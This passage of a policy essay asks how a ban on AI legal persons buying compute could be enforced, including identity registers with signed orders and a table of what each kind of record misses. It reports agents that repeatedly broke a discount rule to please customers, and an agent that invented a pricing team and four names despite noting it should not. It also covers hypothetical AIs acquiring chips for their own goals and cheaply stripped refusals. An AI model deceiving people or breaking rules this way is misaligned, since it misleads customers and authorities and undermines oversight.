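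The first two cases suggest that an agent may break a law it has not thought about but comply once a person mentions it. A ban on buying compute would therefore work better if chip sellers had to state it at the point of sale. But Claudius had no stake in the onions, whereas the danger in Salib and Goldstein's model comes from an AI that could better pursue its own goals with more chips. Nobody has tested whether a reminder would be enough to stop such an AI from buying them.

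Vendo's refusal is encouraging because an AI declined to buy one of the three kinds of asset that the ban would cover. But the model may have refused more because of its training than out of respect for the law. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they could presumably also train them to refuse to buy large amounts of compute for themselves. Such training would not restrain every model because, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, people can cheaply remove trained refusals from a model whose weights are public.

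The discounts are the most worrying case. The agents knew the rule and repeatedly broke it only to please customers. Someone who wanted an AI legal person to buy chips might get it to ignore a ban just by asking often enough.

### Recognising an AI buyer

A seller can't refuse an AI legal person that it mistakes for a human or an ordinary company. Asking the buyer is not enough, because an AI agent may give false answers even if it has no plan to deceive. Claudius once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When one of Andon's founders asked another agent who made sure its prices were fair, it described a pricing team that did not exist. When asked for the team members' names, it noted in its written reasoning that it should not fabricate real ones, and then made up four. A chip seller that asked an AI-run company for its beneficial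 owner might get an equally convincing false answer, so it would need evidence from somebody other than the buyer.

Mona's dealings with the Swedish authorities show that what an AI agent can obtain depends heavily on what a form asks for. Mona got a police permit for outdoor seating through an online service that did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for banking and official business. The police sent back its first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen, but they checked the applicant less carefully than the drawing.

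Some companies deal with the uncertainty by refusing all agents. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking them in October 2026, and that a small Boston company hoped a new protocol would persuade them to stop. This looks much like the over-compliance that sanctions produce. A reliable identity scheme would help both harmless AI legal persons and the sellers who have to turn away harmful ones.

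Most such schemes would rely on digital signatures. An issuer checks the applicant and gives it a secret key, the agent signs each order with the key, and the seller looks up the signature in a register. The signature proves only that somebody with the key placed the order, so its value depends on what the register records:

| What the register records | What a seller could do with it | What it would miss |
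|---|---|---|
| The account holder | Limit the purchases of each account | One model using many accounts |
| The model and version | Add up the purchases of all its copies | A copy that somebody has retrained |
| The person or company that profits | Look for proxies | An AI that controls a business without profiting from it |

Cloudflare's wallet names belong in the first row because each is tied to a customer's account. That suits current law, but a ban on acquiring certain classes of assets would need all three kinds of record.

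An agent trying to evade the ban would not sign as an AI, so sellers of large amounts of compute would still need proof of identity from every buyer, as with gun permits.

The model is the hardest record to verify, because a seller sees only the agent's messages and cannot tell which weights produced them. The company whose chips the agent runs on is much better placed to know. It could issue the agent's key, periodically confirm that the same version was still running, and cancel the key if the weights changed. An AI legal person that ran on its own chips would have no separate company to do these checks.
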